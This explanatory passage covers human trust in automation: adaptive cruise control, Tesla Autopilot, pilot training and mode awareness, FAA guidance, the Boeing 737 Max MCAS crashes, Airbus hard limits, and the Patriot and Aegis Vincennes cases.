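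The AAA Foundation's study of adaptive cruise control gives some evidence that instruction improves drivers' knowledge, but it does not show that instructed drivers crashed less. Knowing a system's limits also does not keep a person attentive. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

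A qualification can also create false confidence. The Asiana pilot was qualified, and an instructor said he had warned the pilot about the limits of the autothrottle. Pilots who can state a rule in a test may still fail to use it in flight, so it is better to test them in a simulator where they have to apply the rule without a prompt. A software update can make a certificate out of date, so users would have to requalify if the update changes what they need to know.

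### What authorities ask for

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group made 18 recommendations to the FAA in 2013. It wanted standards for maintaining manual flying skills, including opportunities for pilots to practise them. To improve mode awareness, it recommended better training and crew procedures in the short term. In the longer term, it wanted designers to create fewer, simpler modes and give pilots better feedback when a mode changes.

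In its 2022 guidance on flight path management, the FAA adopts the recommendations on practice and procedures, for example by asking airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. The guidance is for airlines, so it can change how crews use the existing modes but cannot reduce the number of modes.

The effect of the guidance will be difficult to see in accident figures. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group noted that the accident rate was already the lowest ever. With so few accidents, even a large improvement in mode awareness could take many years to show. For the group's own data, observers recorded mode problems on normal flights, and airlines would learn more by doing the same before and after a change.

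Kahn and colleagues recommend that designers follow a consistent philosophy and explain any departure from it to existing users. Their main example is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing had traditionally given the pilot final authority, but on the Max it added software called MCAS that could move the aircraft's nose by itself, and it told pilots too little about it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators found that pilots had not responded to the software's unintended activation in the way Boeing had assumed they would.

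Consistency between models protects pilots' habits when they change aircraft, but Mumaw thinks the wish to preserve it is also one reason confusing interfaces have survived. A consistent design philosophy can also fail in unusual conditions. Boeing's usual limits warn pilots but let them override, while Airbus sets hard limits that prevent pilots from putting the aircraft in danger. Air France 447, an Airbus, lost its hard limit against stalling when the crew needed it.

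Kahn and colleagues say organisations should regularly review their rules for using automation and update them as the technology changes. They compare the Army's Patriot air-defence system with Aegis, a similar system on Navy ships. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training relied on drills. The Navy taught its crews that parts of Aegis could fail, and had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft.

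The Navy's approach guards against the uncritical trust that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but it depends on the crew reading the system correctly under pressure. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported it as a military aircraft that was descending.
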